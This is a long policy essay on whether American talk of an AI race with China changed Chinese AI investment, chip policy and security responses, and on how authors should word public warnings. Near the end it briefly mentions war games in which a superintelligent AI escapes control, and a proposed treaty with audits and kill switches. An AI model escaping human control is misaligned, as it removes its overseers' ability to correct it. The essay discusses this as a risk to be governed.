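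On 23 September, the day Xi's visit to the United States began, Xie wrote in *People's Daily* that the two countries should compete over who does better at innovation, safety and global governance. They must not put up a "silicon curtain" or stage an AI version of "Star Wars", he added, as the Chinese technology site TMTPost reported. He had used almost the same images in June at a dinner for American businesspeople, but referred then to an iron curtain. TMTPost's report of that speech draws on the embassy's own Chinese text.

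So Xie told the Party's readers much what he told Americans, which counts against the idea that China has one message for foreigners and another for home. But the comparison is imperfect, because an ambassador's article in *People's Daily* on the first day of a state visit is also meant for the Americans who will read a translation. "Star Wars" might also mean more to older Chinese readers because of its part in the origins of the 863 Program. Xie mentioned it as something to avoid and did not say what China would do if it happened again.

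The response to Trump's new name for AI is another test, since an official who feared an American bid for superintelligence would find the name very provocative. On 27 September the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's journal of theory, carried the Foreign Ministry's answer to a question about it. The spokesperson said that China took the American position seriously and respected the American term, and that everyone could keep discussing the matter as the technology developed. Xinhua's Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions "superintelligence" only in the passage on Trump's remarks, after farm products and energy in a list of areas for cooperation.

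These texts are calm, and Chinese readers were meant to see them. Officials may have been calm because they understood that Trump was only renaming AI. But they also had reasons to sound calm whatever they felt, because the two governments were trying to preserve a tariff truce and had planned a fourth summit for December. Their calm tone in a year of summits is therefore only slight evidence that nobody in Beijing was worried.

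The commentary on Anthropic and the Pentagon is better evidence of what people in China read when no summit is at stake. It does express something like alarm, but about an American military that will use AI without restraint and a government that will take what it needs from companies. It is hard to tell whether this is propaganda or sincere worry, because an editor told to make the American military look dangerous and an editor who believed it was dangerous would both have published the same commentary.

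State media have also printed the critics' argument. *Beijing Review*, an English-language state magazine, ran an essay by the Brazilian social scientist Edemilson Paraná in its 15 October issue. He argues that race narratives can become "performative", with American restrictions and Chinese self-reliance each prompting more of the other. Paraná treats the rivalry as real and expects strategic competition to continue.

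Beijing Review's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026) is not independent support for the critics, because the critics' argument is convenient for Beijing. It blames the United States for the first mistake and makes Chinese acceleration look like a reaction. A state magazine would have reason to print it even if China had been racing all along. Beijing's interest in the argument doesn't make it wrong, just as Anthropic's commercial interests don't make "2028" wrong.

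One remark from inside China comes closer to what the critics predict. In Shanghai in 2025, a participant reportedly said that the American AI Action Plan had made it harder to argue for safeguards in China. The remark is second-hand and the speaker is unnamed, so it is weak evidence. But it describes a way for the race claim to do damage without frightening China's leaders. Chinese opponents of regulation could quote Washington's promise to win and its plans to cut rules, just as American companies quote China's progress, and advocates of caution would then lose arguments they might have won. Better evidence would be a written statement in Chinese from a named regulator or scientist in China, saying that opponents had used the American plan to defeat a particular rule.

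## Whether China's conduct has changed, and why

Chinese spending on AI grew quickly in 2026, and Chinese labs released models close to the best American ones. The race narrative is self-fulfilling only if this effort is at least partly a response to Americans' claims about a race. But American chip controls, the arrival of powerful new models and the Chinese government's economic plans could each also have caused this effort.

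### Four possible causes

Each cause should leave different traces in when Chinese effort rose, what it went into and what reasons people gave.

| Cause | When effort should rise | What it should go into | Reasons people should give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race talk | Some time after the essays and speeches, so from mid-2024 | A concentrated push for superintelligence | American plans for dominance |
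| Chip controls | After October 2022 and each later tightening | Chinese chips, and ways to do more with fewer | Dependence on American suppliers |
| Demonstrated capabilities | After striking new models appear | Matching those models or defending against them | What the models can do |
| Domestic economic aims | With the planning calendar and customers' demand | Uses of AI in factories, offices and services | Growth and productivity |

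Stated reasons are the weakest of these clues. A chief executive who promises AGI may be talking to investors, and a ministry that wants money will describe its project in whatever terms the leadership favours. The causes can also work together. If race talk helped to tighten the chip controls, and the controls led China to spend more on chips, then both contributed to that spending.

### What Beijing's plans promise

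An essay on the site Personal Learnings points out that the AI+ Initiative of August 2025 does not directly mention AGI, and that Xi did not mention AGI when he spoke about AI at a Politburo study session that year. The policy's name is also older than the American essays. According to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a newsletter issue on that spring's policy documents, the premier's annual work report mentioned an "AI+ Initiative" in March 2024, three months before "Situational Awareness" appeared.

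China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026, which sets policy until 2030, contains the term that often stands for AGI. The government promises to explore development paths for it. The term had not appeared in a major national policy document since a brief mention at a Politburo meeting in 2023.

The term is 通用人工智能. The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence", and the first two mean "general-purpose" or "in common use", so the phrase can describe a machine that matches the human mind or just a program that can do many tasks. Specialists writing about the plan for the same DigiChina forum translated it differently. Paul Triolo used "artificial general intelligence", and Johanna Costigan used "general-purpose AI".

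The context supports Costigan's reading. Elsewhere the plan pairs general-purpose models with models for particular industries, which suggests that "general" is meant as the opposite of "specialised". A *People's Daily* article explained the term in the same way after the 2023 Politburo meeting. However, a scientist seeking money for research on human-level AI could still quote the plan in an application.

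The premier's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for a single year, does not mention AGI. Costigan concludes that Chinese leaders think AGI is worth exploring over five years but not urgent enough to be a priority for 2026. If they had expected superintelligence by 2028, as Anthropic does, they would hardly have left AGI out of the report.

The plan's language on chips is much more urgent. Triolo notes that the previous plan came before the broad American controls, and that in the new one the government demands "decisive breakthroughs" in core technologies. Kendra Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium China, thinks the controls also prompted several of the plan's more mundane measures. The government wants to send computing jobs to underused data centres, stop local officials from building pointless ones and move organisations onto large cloud services. All of these would make fuller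 use of the chips China already has.

Some of the plan's language sounds like a race. Martin Chorzempa, of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, counts 52 mentions of AI, against six in the 2021 plan, and compares phrases about "fierce international competition" and winning "the strategic initiative" with the language of Trump's AI Action Plan. But the Party has described economic campaigns in military terms for decades, and its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 long predates Aschenbrenner's writing about superintelligence. The phrases fit a rivalry between states at least as well as a race for dominance.

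### How much money, and how concentrated?

The research firm Rhodium Group estimated in *Examining China's AI Financing* (September 2026) that China's AI build-out was 15 to 20 per cent the size of America's. It expected Chinese capital spending on AI to double in 2026, to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), and to pass 1.2 trillion yuan in 2027.

The growth came late and suddenly. The investment bank Jefferies calculated that Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent together invested 126 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026, 105 per cent more than a year earlier. Over the latest four quarters, however, investment by Chinese cloud companies rose by only 30 per cent, and their American rivals' by 76 per cent, according to the Chinese financial site JRJ. At those rates, Chinese investment shrank by about a quarter relative to American investment. That does not look like a sprint, although companies that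 can't buy the chips they want will spend less however eager they are.

China looks stronger in buildings and electricity. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China, against 56 gigawatts in the United States at the end of 2026. But data centres can hold old or ordinary chips, so capacity in gigawatts is a poor guide to how large a model China could train. Earlier published estimates of Chinese capacity differed by a factor of 15, which is a reason to treat all such comparisons as rough.

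A government racing for superintelligence would also want its best chips in one place, because training a very large model works best when the chips are close together and have fast connections. That is why "AI 2027" has China send most of its new chips to a single site.

China has a programme to pool computing power, but so far it has mostly catalogued computing resources. Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, said at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that about 70 per cent of the country's computing resources were in a database that updates in real time. He said selected companies would begin to share tasks over the next five years, but moving work freely between providers could take one or two decades. China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026) reports his hope that users would one day get computing power as easily as electricity.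 Such a grid would serve many customers well, but it's poorly suited to training one enormous model.

The government is preparing to spend more on the grid's physical infrastructure. Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) describes a draft plan to spend around 2 trillion yuan over five years on linked computing hubs, mostly run by state telecoms companies. At least 80 per cent of the technology would be Chinese, according to The Next Web's *China is drafting a $295bn plan to build AI data centres* (2026). The plan averages $59 billion a year, and four American companies planned to spend eleven times that amount in 2026.

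One announcement from the Shanghai conference is more consistent with a race. Sugon, a state-backed server maker, said it had completed a cluster of 100,000 AI chips built entirely from Chinese technology. Sceptics had argued in early 2025 that nobody in China was building on that scale, and that argument is now out of date. But the cluster is only one site, and Sugon's vice-president talked about independence from foreign suppliers, the motive we would expect chip controls to create.

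### Does Beijing want AGI?

In early 2025, ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, published *An anon asks the question*, which presents the dispute as a debate between a Believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a Skeptic. The debate took place just after DeepSeek's R1 had persuaded many people that Chinese companies could catch up.

The Believer points to what followed the release of DeepSeek's R1. Within weeks the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had met Premier Li Qiang and Xi. Gao Wen, who had once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in *People's Daily* that AI was moving from its "weak" to its "strong" phase and was a commanding height in competition between great powers. The Bank of China promised a trillion yuan for the AI industry over five years. Alibaba pledged to spend more on cloud and AI hardware in three years than it had invested in the previous decade. Liang and several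 other founders openly said they were aiming for AGI.

The Skeptic replies that Liang got nothing for AGI in that year's work report, which promoted AI in phones and other products. The Bank of China's money was also for robots, new materials and low-flying aircraft. When the industry ministry funded "AGI" projects, it wanted data centres with 1,024 chips, a tiny number by American standards, and listed AGI alongside the metaverse. Licences for new chatbots sometimes took months, a delay that a government in a hurry would not have tolerated.

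ChinaTalk thought the Skeptic had the better case, especially about the government. Later in 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke reached the same conclusion in The Wire China. Both judgements came before the models that reopened the dispute.

In mid-2026 the start-up Zhipu, also called Z.ai, released GLM-5.2, and Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, both close to the American frontier. An article in The Wire China that year attributed the surprise at these models to a misconception. Observers had seen Beijing promoting applications and inferred that China was "not AGI-pilled", meaning it did not believe AGI was near or worth pursuing. Some then concluded that Chinese labs weren't working at the frontier or had fallen far behind.

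That criticism is right about the labs. Their founders had announced their aims for years, and in January 2026 several of them spoke at AGI-Next, a Beijing summit organised by Zhipu and Tsinghua University, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Nobody should have inferred from the government's interest in factories that Chinese companies could not build good models, since a government that wants AI in every factory needs good models.

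However, strong models are weaker evidence about what the government wants. ChinaTalk had deliberately treated intent and ability as separate questions, and K3 mainly bears on ability. It is also unclear how much the state contributed. Triolo reports an allegation that Moonshot used Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in South-East Asia, and Anthropic has argued that Chinese labs stay close partly by copying American models. If those claims are true, foreign technology helped the labs get this far, regardless of what Beijing had planned.

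The labs' own idea of AGI is also more modest than Aschenbrenner's superintelligence. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) report that three of them heard people across Chinese labs at the Shanghai conference define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. Alibaba's chief executive had similarly justified pursuing AGI by arguing that wages make up half of the world's output, so AI that could do most human work would create the largest industry on Earth. A company could pursue AGI for that reason even without American competition. Qian reports in *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* that AGI has become such a popular business buzzword that a Shanghai bar is named after it.

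The state has moved closer to at least one lab. Graylin says that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and that its valuation depends on expected government support. This is probably the best new evidence for the Believer. Yet *China's AI financing gap* (Stan 2026) quotes Liang as saying in November 2026 that "we simply can't afford to train the largest models". A government determined to reach superintelligence first could have given him the money. Liang may have been exaggerating to get more, and money can't buy chips that China can't import, but his complaint is hard to reconcile with a crash programme.

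Chinese labs also kept giving away their best models. Anyone, including Americans, can download GLM-5.2 and K3. Kristy Loke, a contributor to the Shanghai report, argues that Xi's commitment to openness implicitly rejects the idea that a lead of a few months could be decisive. If Chinese leaders believed in a decisive strategic advantage, they would have a strong reason to stop their companies from publishing frontier models. By the summer of 2026, some officials were reportedly considering such restrictions.

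### A model as a test

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model could find and exploit software flaws by itself, including one that had gone unnoticed for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Anthropic withheld it from the public and gave selected companies access so that they could repair their systems first. Five weeks later, Anthropic published "2028". Chinese readers' reactions to the model's capability and to the argument in "2028" are easier to compare because both came from the same American company in the same spring.

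Chinese technology writers mostly believed what Anthropic said about the model, even though many of them knew Claude as "anti-China AI". One anonymous security researcher, quoted in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, joked that if Anthropic's account was accurate, half the people in internet security should jump into a river. He did expect the model to let unskilled people carry out serious attacks.

Mythos had found serious flaws in software that Chinese banks, hospitals and power companies also use. China-based analysts at the consultancy IDC worried that Anthropic's partners would learn about the flaws early and fix them, while Chinese companies would have to find them on their own. Writers for the start-up publication Founder Park feared that if American labs stopped selling their best models, trailing labs would have nothing to copy and might never find out how those models worked.

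People closer to the state took up the subject in June. In *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (2026), Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state-linked research body, wrote that the model made it more urgent for China to control its own technology, and called this a matter of "fundamental national interests". Later that month, ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) reported that security firms and state universities were building their own AI agents and training specialists for both defence and attack.

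*China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026) reported in July that Chinese officials had met Alibaba and ByteDance to discuss restricting access to China's most advanced models. In August, Semafor's *China's AI ecosystem gears up to challenge US* (2026) noted reports that ByteDance was developing a rival to Mythos. The same month, The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* summarised a Bloomberg report that Chinese officials feared Mythos could become an offensive cyber weapon and resented being unable to use it even for ordinary purposes.

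Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, made the clearest official statement in a September article that named Mythos and an OpenAI model as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He warned of serious risks to the systems that run China's essential services, as Martin (2026) reported in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*. The next day, the internet regulator published guidance that lists loss of control over AI as a core risk.

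Amodei's arguments drew a milder response. Within days of Chen's warning, Amodei's call for a slowdown drew only a complaint from a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, reported in Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). A state newspaper had earlier dismissed "2028" as lobbying. The essays of 2024 and 2025 were widely read in China but are not known to have led to any meeting between officials and companies.

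This is the strongest evidence for demonstrated capabilities as the explanation, and it fits Aschenbrenner's prediction that leaps in AI itself would make the Party take the technology seriously. But the comparison is less clean than a real experiment for several reasons.

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos when it released the model, and in June the US government cut off foreign access entirely. The IDC analysts and the officials in the Bloomberg report complained about exclusion as well as danger. If Anthropic had sold the model in China, people there might have admired it and rushed to order it. Some of the reaction was therefore to an American restriction, much like a chip control.

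Anthropic's words also mattered, because most people in China could not try Mythos and had to rely on the company's description of it, though the company gave examples that experts could check. Anyone who had read "The Adolescence of Technology" also knew that Anthropic's CEO ranked the CCP first among the actors he feared. The essay changed nothing in January, but it could have made Mythos look more threatening in April.

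The responses that followed were also mostly about cybersecurity. Chen named hacking risks, but his first concern was political rumours and other content that could threaten Party rule. The universities were training defenders and attackers. Only ByteDance's reported model resembles an attempt to catch up at the frontier, and a company that sells AI would want to match the best product on the market anyway. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, sounded confident rather than frightened when he told Elon Musk in June that a Chinese model would match Mythos before the end of the year.

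Beijing did not move quickly to restrict its labs' models. GLM-5.2 and K3 both came out after Mythos, with no sign that anyone in government had examined them closely. Lab leaders told Graylin in July that nobody was pressing them to keep their models closed. He offers three possible explanations: the labs had not yet heard about the restrictions officials were discussing, officials disagreed among themselves, or the restrictions were narrow. If Beijing does restrict access to its best models, it would be adopting the kind of secrecy that securitisation theory predicts and that Rendall and colleagues found to be absent.

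### What the chip controls did

In ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding repeats an older warning that the controls might speed up China's efforts to make its own advanced chips and reshape supply chains in ways that weaken future controls. He thinks this drawback looks small to people who expect AI to transform national power within two years, but large if the change takes a decade or more.

Anthropic replies that "little evidence suggests" China's efforts will challenge the American lead in advanced computing. It notes that China's main chip programmes predate the broad controls, and cites a forecast that Huawei's output of computing power, already a tiny fraction of Nvidia's, will fall to 2 per cent of Nvidia's in 2027.

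Ding and Anthropic could both be right, because Ding is asking whether China moved faster than it otherwise would have, while Anthropic is asking whether it moved fast enough to catch up. Huawei could double its output because of the controls and still fall further behind Nvidia. Ding's question matters more for the self-fulfilling argument, which requires only that the other side speed up.

The history supports the view that American pressure had some effect on China's drive to make its own chips. China already had that goal in 2014, when it set up its first large national chip fund. But American pressure also began before the controls of October 2022. In 2018 Washington imposed sanctions on the Chinese telecoms company ZTE. Within weeks Xi told leading scientists that China could not obtain, buy or beg for core technologies, and Loke describes the debate that followed about which parts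 of the chip supply chain to bring home. Anthropic's point about dates therefore shows that the 2022 controls did not start the drive, but it does not settle how much American restrictions as a whole intensified it.

Companies' purchases in 2026 give more direct evidence. In May, ByteDance raised its planned capital spending by at least a quarter and gave Chinese chips a larger share. Feng (2026), in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*, attributes the shift to geopolitical risk and Beijing's wishes. In November, Washington tightened its limits on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Within about two weeks, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers, according to four people familiar with the plans. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026)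 links the change to the new restrictions. The timing, target and stated reason all fit a response to chip controls.

Even after Trump loosened the controls and allowed sales of the H200, Beijing limited imports of the chip to protect Chinese chipmakers, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Beijing may have expected to lose its supply again after losing it once, and the November restrictions showed that this was reasonable. Or it may have been following ordinary industrial policy, since many governments protect industries they want to grow. Chinese officials have also made local chips cheaper to use, reportedly halving electricity bills for some data centres that install them, so companies would have had a reason to switch even without new American rules.

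Engineers in Shanghai say Huawei's chips are about two generations behind the leading ones, and labs still lose time adapting their models to Chinese chips. Most labs therefore continue to train their best models on foreign chips in other countries, the practice Washington's November rules targeted.

When Graylin asked people at the conference what they wanted from the United States, they talked mostly about export controls and the lists of companies that American firms may not freely supply. Removal from those lists was the most frequent request, and access to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC was another. He doesn't report anyone asking Americans to stop talking about a race. That is some evidence that restrictions hurt more than rhetoric. But people at such meetings ask for things Washington can grant, and they may not have raised rhetoric because no official can promise that American essayists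 will change their tone.

### Scoring the explanations

| Cause | Timing | Targets | Stated reasons | What it explains best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race talk | Poor; AI+ came before the essays | Poor; no known crash programme | Slight; some talk of fierce competition | Little that the other causes don't |
| Chip controls | Good, especially in late 2026 | Good | Good | Spending on Chinese chips and shared computing power |
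| Demonstrated capabilities | Good after Mythos; fair after ChatGPT and R1 | Good for cybersecurity | Good | The security response of 2026 |
| Domestic economic aims | Good; AI+ dates from early 2024 | Good | Good | The main direction of AI policy |

Race talk is the weakest explanation when treated as a direct cause. Supporters of this explanation could say that China has not had time to respond, given how long it took to answer Reagan's Star Wars speech, and that a real superintelligence project would be secret. China hid its early nuclear weapons programme, and nobody outside the government knows with much confidence how many AI chips the country has or how they are being used. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* gives four writers' estimates of the chance that the state would keep a Chinese equivalent of Mythos for itself, ranging from 10 to 45 per cent. These are fair reasons not to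 rule out race talk, but they are not evidence that it changed China's conduct.

Several of the most striking facts, including the jump in investment in the second quarter of 2026, don't help distinguish between the four causes. Mythos appeared at the start of that quarter, but companies usually plan data centres well in advance, and customer demand was soaring. China Daily's *Nation's AI rise seen boosting intelligent computing power* (2026) reports that IDC and the server maker Inspur attributed growth to AI agents, which use far more computing power than chatbots. Inspur profits from that growth, but its explanation is plausible. Memory chips had also become more expensive, so part of the extra money bought no extra computing power.

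The promise to explore AGI doesn't settle the question either. Officials might have added it because American labs talk about AGI, because ChatGPT and its successors impressed them, or because a general-purpose model is useful in a factory. Kimi K3 could likewise have come from ambition, fear or a start-up's need for customers.

The budgets that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance moved in late 2026 are better evidence, and they are also the most likely case of race talk having an indirect effect. In May Anthropic had asked Washington to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in foreign data centres. Washington restricted that use in November, and within weeks the three companies were shifting money to Chinese chips. If Anthropic's argument helped bring about the restriction, an American essay changed what China built. No public evidence shows that the argument helped, and the Commerce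 Department had been closing gaps in its chip rules long before Anthropic asked. Even if it did help, the result was more Chinese chips, which would be useful in a race to superintelligence but which China would want for many other reasons.

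## Whether and how to warn in public

Someone who believes that a dictatorship with superintelligence might never fall has to decide whether to say so, as Aschenbrenner had to in 2024. A public warning might prompt a dictatorship to start building superintelligence, but silence might leave democracies with poorly guarded labs and no plan.

In the interview *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, on the day "Situational Awareness" came out, Dwarkesh Patel pointed out to Aschenbrenner that people in China would hear the interview and read the essays, and that one of Aschenbrenner's fears was China waking up to AGI. Aschenbrenner called it "a tough trade-off". He accepted that people in China would read his work, but said the ideas were already partly out because people were thinking seriously about AGI. He said he might not have published the same views a year earlier, when that was less true. His main reason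 for publishing was that a government project would need broad support from both American parties. He hoped more people would read him in the United States than in China.

A few minutes earlier, he had said he was very unsure how seriously China was taking AGI and had little sense of what its elite thought. He therefore accepted the risk of prompting China to take AGI more seriously without claiming to know how large that risk was.

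### The case for keeping quiet

Richard Hanania, an American political commentator, replied in "Will Leopold Awaken the Chinese Giant" that it hardly matters how many Chinese people read Aschenbrenner, because if the essays persuade American policymakers that AI is mainly a matter of national security, China's leaders will pick up the idea from Washington.

Hanania's evidence comes from biotechnology. China restricts genetic enhancement more tightly than the United States does, though supporters of the technology have sometimes warned that China, free of Western scruples, would soon produce super-intelligent babies. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui created the first gene-edited babies, Western ethicists protested, and he was soon serving a three-year prison sentence. Hanania thinks officials often do what seems appropriate for a government like theirs, which they judge by watching other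 governments. In his view, China has no programme to breed geniuses because no other country has one.

He also argues that Chinese interest in AI makes things worse whether or not superintelligence is easy to control. Without that interest, the United States could build superintelligence without a rival if control is easy, or slow down without needing anyone else's agreement if control is hard. He suggests quietly improving security at the labs, in case China does start a crash programme, and otherwise not presenting AI as a security issue.

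The 863 Program gives this argument some support, since Chinese scientists used an American announcement to win money for a programme of their own. But Hanania assumed, like Aschenbrenner, that superintelligence would arrive by about 2027, so China would have had to stay uninterested for only two or three years. He writes that a longer wait would need a different analysis. The expected wait has grown. In a July 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo put his median estimate for the full automation of AI research at the end of 2028. China's 2017 plan had also already connected AI with national security, so China was more interested than Hanania supposed.

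Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, made a different argument in a November 2024 comment that Garrison Lovely added to Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. Drawing on what the American physicist Steve Hsu had said after a trip to Beijing and Shanghai, Branwen wrote that the Chinese were happy to let Americans pay for the breakthroughs and then copy them cheaply, much as the carmaker BYD had followed Tesla. He argued that the United States would win a race China had not joined, and that this victory would show Xi what he had missed and start a real race. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Branwen asks what the winner would do with a lead of a year or two. It could hack Chinese labs, bomb them, share the technology or do nothing, and he doubts that advocates of racing have chosen among these options.

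Aschenbrenner's answer was to offer China a deal from a position of strength. Branwen would reply that a government with a short lead and other worries may not carry out a plan proposed in an essay.

His account of China is weaker. Larks (2024) reposted the comment on a forum as *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy*, and a reader there quoted Hsu. Hsu had described national plans to build data centres and chips and to keep up with AI. He then clarified that Chinese government and industry were planning together to stay at the frontier, including in AGI, though he had found few people there who expected a sudden transformation of the world. This sounds like ordinary rivalry between states, in which China is not content to follow.

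Branwen's argument is also more about racing than about publishing. In his story, Xi starts taking AGI seriously when Americans demonstrate a working system. If the labs kept building, essayists would not prevent that by staying silent.

### The case for speaking

Hanania and Aschenbrenner agree that the labs need better security and differ mainly about whether anyone can arrange it discreetly. A company can hire guards without announcing it, but keeping out a foreign intelligence service costs money and slows research, and a company that does this alone may fall behind one that doesn't. If the government has to require it of every company, Congress will probably have to debate the reason. Sudden secrecy can itself alarm a rival, as it alarmed Flyorov in 1942.

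Governments can also be slow to notice a danger. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, recalls in *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner* that anyone paying attention could see the Covid pandemic coming by February 2020, but the American government acted only after it was too late. He thinks Washington or Beijing could similarly fail to notice the arrival of AGI. Hanania hopes China will. But the United States might too, and nobody can publish an essay to alert one government and keep the other from reading it.

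Silence may not hide much from the Chinese government. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he assumes Chinese intelligence has deeply penetrated every American AI company. He gave no evidence, but if he is even partly right, some Chinese officials know more about the labs' progress than American voters do. Since Anthropic announced Mythos, China's minister of state security has written publicly about the danger of American models. In 2024 a cautious author might have slowed the spread of the idea that AGI was near by staying silent. By late 2026 it was too late for that, and the main thing an author could still withhold was advice on how Americans should respond.

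Publishing also lets a democracy's citizens take part in the decision. "AI 2027" reached Vice-President JD Vance, as a private memo might have, but a memo would not have reached the employees of AI companies. On Lawfare's podcast in August 2026, Kokotajlo said he was encouraged that 1,000 of them had signed a petition for the government to be able to slow AI development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had broadly endorsed it. He didn't claim his own writing had caused this.

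### What Chinese leaders might learn

Some Western writing about AI could make an agreement easier. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders probably don't take the loss of control over AI very seriously, and probably believe that time is on their side. He expects them to refuse a deal as long as they hold both views. Essays that explain how people could lose control of AI might change the first view, and Chinese articles have already carried that warning to a large audience. Hanania's own example suggests that such warnings could work, because if Beijing follows the West, it can adopt Western fears as well as Western ambitions, as it may have done when it punished He Jiankui.

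Kokotajlo's team has run about 100 war games on the arrival of superintelligence. In a fair number of them, the American and Chinese players agreed to shut AI down, but usually after a superintelligent AI had escaped control. War games are poor evidence of what real leaders would do, but if fear of AI is what makes leaders negotiate, it would be better for them to feel it before an AI escapes.

His other reason why Beijing might negotiate is more awkward for critics of the race narrative, because it contains most of that narrative. Chinese leaders might realise that they won't catch up, that superintelligence is only a few years away, and that they can't accept being even six months behind. A government that came to believe this might ask for a deal, or it might put everything it had into a crash programme. It would be more likely to negotiate if Washington had already shown that it would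 accept limits too. Telling Beijing that it is losing when nobody is offering a deal is therefore riskier than explaining how AI could escape control.

### The cost of denying a race

Critics who think talk of a race is dangerous can make the opposite mistake of denying that there is one. If China is racing, their denial could lead Americans to neglect security at the labs. The critics would also lose credibility, and people might ignore their next warning against overreaction.

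DeepSeek released R1 about two months after Branwen wrote "There is no race." *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* is an online discussion of whether such denials had been wrong. One participant still saw no evidence in R1 of a government race, but granted that R1 had made the CCP more interested in AGI. Another asked what evidence would prove the denials wrong.

Critics would do well to say in advance what would change their minds. They could name, for example, Beijing moving most of its best chips to one state-run site and stopping its companies from publishing their strongest models. If critics don't commit to a test, they can explain away each new Chinese success, just as an official can treat any Chinese response as proof of a race.

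Lovely's wording was safer than Branwen's because Lovely had said only that the congressional commission gave no evidence of a Chinese race, and the release of R1 did not disprove that.

The two mistakes also differ in how easily a government can undo them. If the United States secures its labs against a Chinese effort that never comes, it wastes some money. If it starts a crash programme for the same reason, China may respond with its own, and cancelling the American programme might not end the Chinese one. Someone unsure whether China is racing can therefore support better lab security without supporting a crash programme.

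### One warning in eight forms

Most authors will decide to say something, so the wording matters. This invented sentence combines several common claims: "America must win the race to superintelligence, or the Chinese Communist Party will rule the world for ever." An author could keep or change each part, and each choice depends on a guess about Chinese officials.

| Choice | Example | What it assumes about how Beijing reads |
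|---|---|---|
| Forecast | "The first country to build superintelligence may be able to overpower the rest." | Officials weigh the argument and don't decide to grab the prize |
| Exhortation | "America must build superintelligence first." | Officials take it as one person's opinion, or it deters them |
| "Race" | "America and China are racing to superintelligence." | Officials already think so, and the word adds nothing |
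| "Competition" | "America and China are competing in AI." | Officials give some weight to a milder word, even alongside chip controls |
| Threat to a regime | "Superintelligence could keep the Communist Party in power for ever." | Officials don't hear a call to overthrow them |
| Limits on everyone | "Nobody should build superintelligence unless others can inspect the work." | Officials believe that the limits would bind Americans too |
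| Private briefing | The original sentence, for American officials only | Chinese spies don't hear of it, and officials read nothing into the silence |
| Open essay | The original sentence, with the author's evidence | Officials can tell an author from a government |

A forecast can encourage a race, even though it sounds more neutral than an exhortation. A Chinese official who reads it may decide that a lead is worth more than he had thought, which in the earlier game was enough to make him race. The forecast is safer if its author adds that the first country to build superintelligence may lose control of it. An exhortation also gives the official evidence about American intentions, and the evidence is stronger if the author advises the government.

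Roggeveen, of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, offers a useful test for the word "race". It fits or not depending on whether AI will be a weapon that eclipses even nuclear ones, and whether the United States and China are already in a struggle for survival like the Second World War. If their situation is more like the Cold War, "competition" is more accurate. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* gives another reason to prefer the milder word, arguing that as good models become cheap and plentiful, the advantage goes to whoever uses AI best across the economy. But an author who believes a lead in AI would be decisive gains little by writing "competition", because Chinese officials can see what the author wants Washington to do.

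Naming the CCP does the most to make survival seem at stake, and the argument rarely needs it. Any government or company that controlled superintelligence might be impossible to remove, and "AI 2027" has already argued this about Americans. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that China and Russia might fear an American company's superintelligence because it could topple their governments or kill their leaders. A call for limits on everyone addresses that fear only if the limits are equal. Chinese commentators dismissed Amodei's proposal to slow down partly because it was designed to preserve an American lead.

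Private briefings can leak, and outsiders can't correct errors in them. The public learned of Altman's 2017 warning to intelligence officers only years later. But when Branwen made his mistake about Hsu in public, readers corrected it within days.

Authors also can't count on anyone reading their qualifications. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, expected most people to know the AI Futures Project's latest scenario only as a few short points, starting with "slow down AI" and "make a deal with China". Chinese editors also shorten American essays. The safest course is to write the sentence most likely to be kept as if it were the only one that readers in Beijing would see.

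### A plan without a winner

The scenario Mowshowitz was discussing, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (subtitled "Plan A"), came out in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) introduced it as a prescription from the group behind "AI 2027". *AI 2040* is a recommendation told as a story, in which the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030, when it would otherwise have arrived, to 2040.

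Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, tells a story in which two governments make a deal that does not require them to trust each other. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and trace the existing ones, of which the team thinks the governments could find 98.5 per cent. Each government then puts its chips in data centres that the other's auditors can inspect. AI companies publish how they train their models, so anyone can see whether a project is dangerous. If the deal collapses, either government can use a kill switch to disable the other's new data centres.

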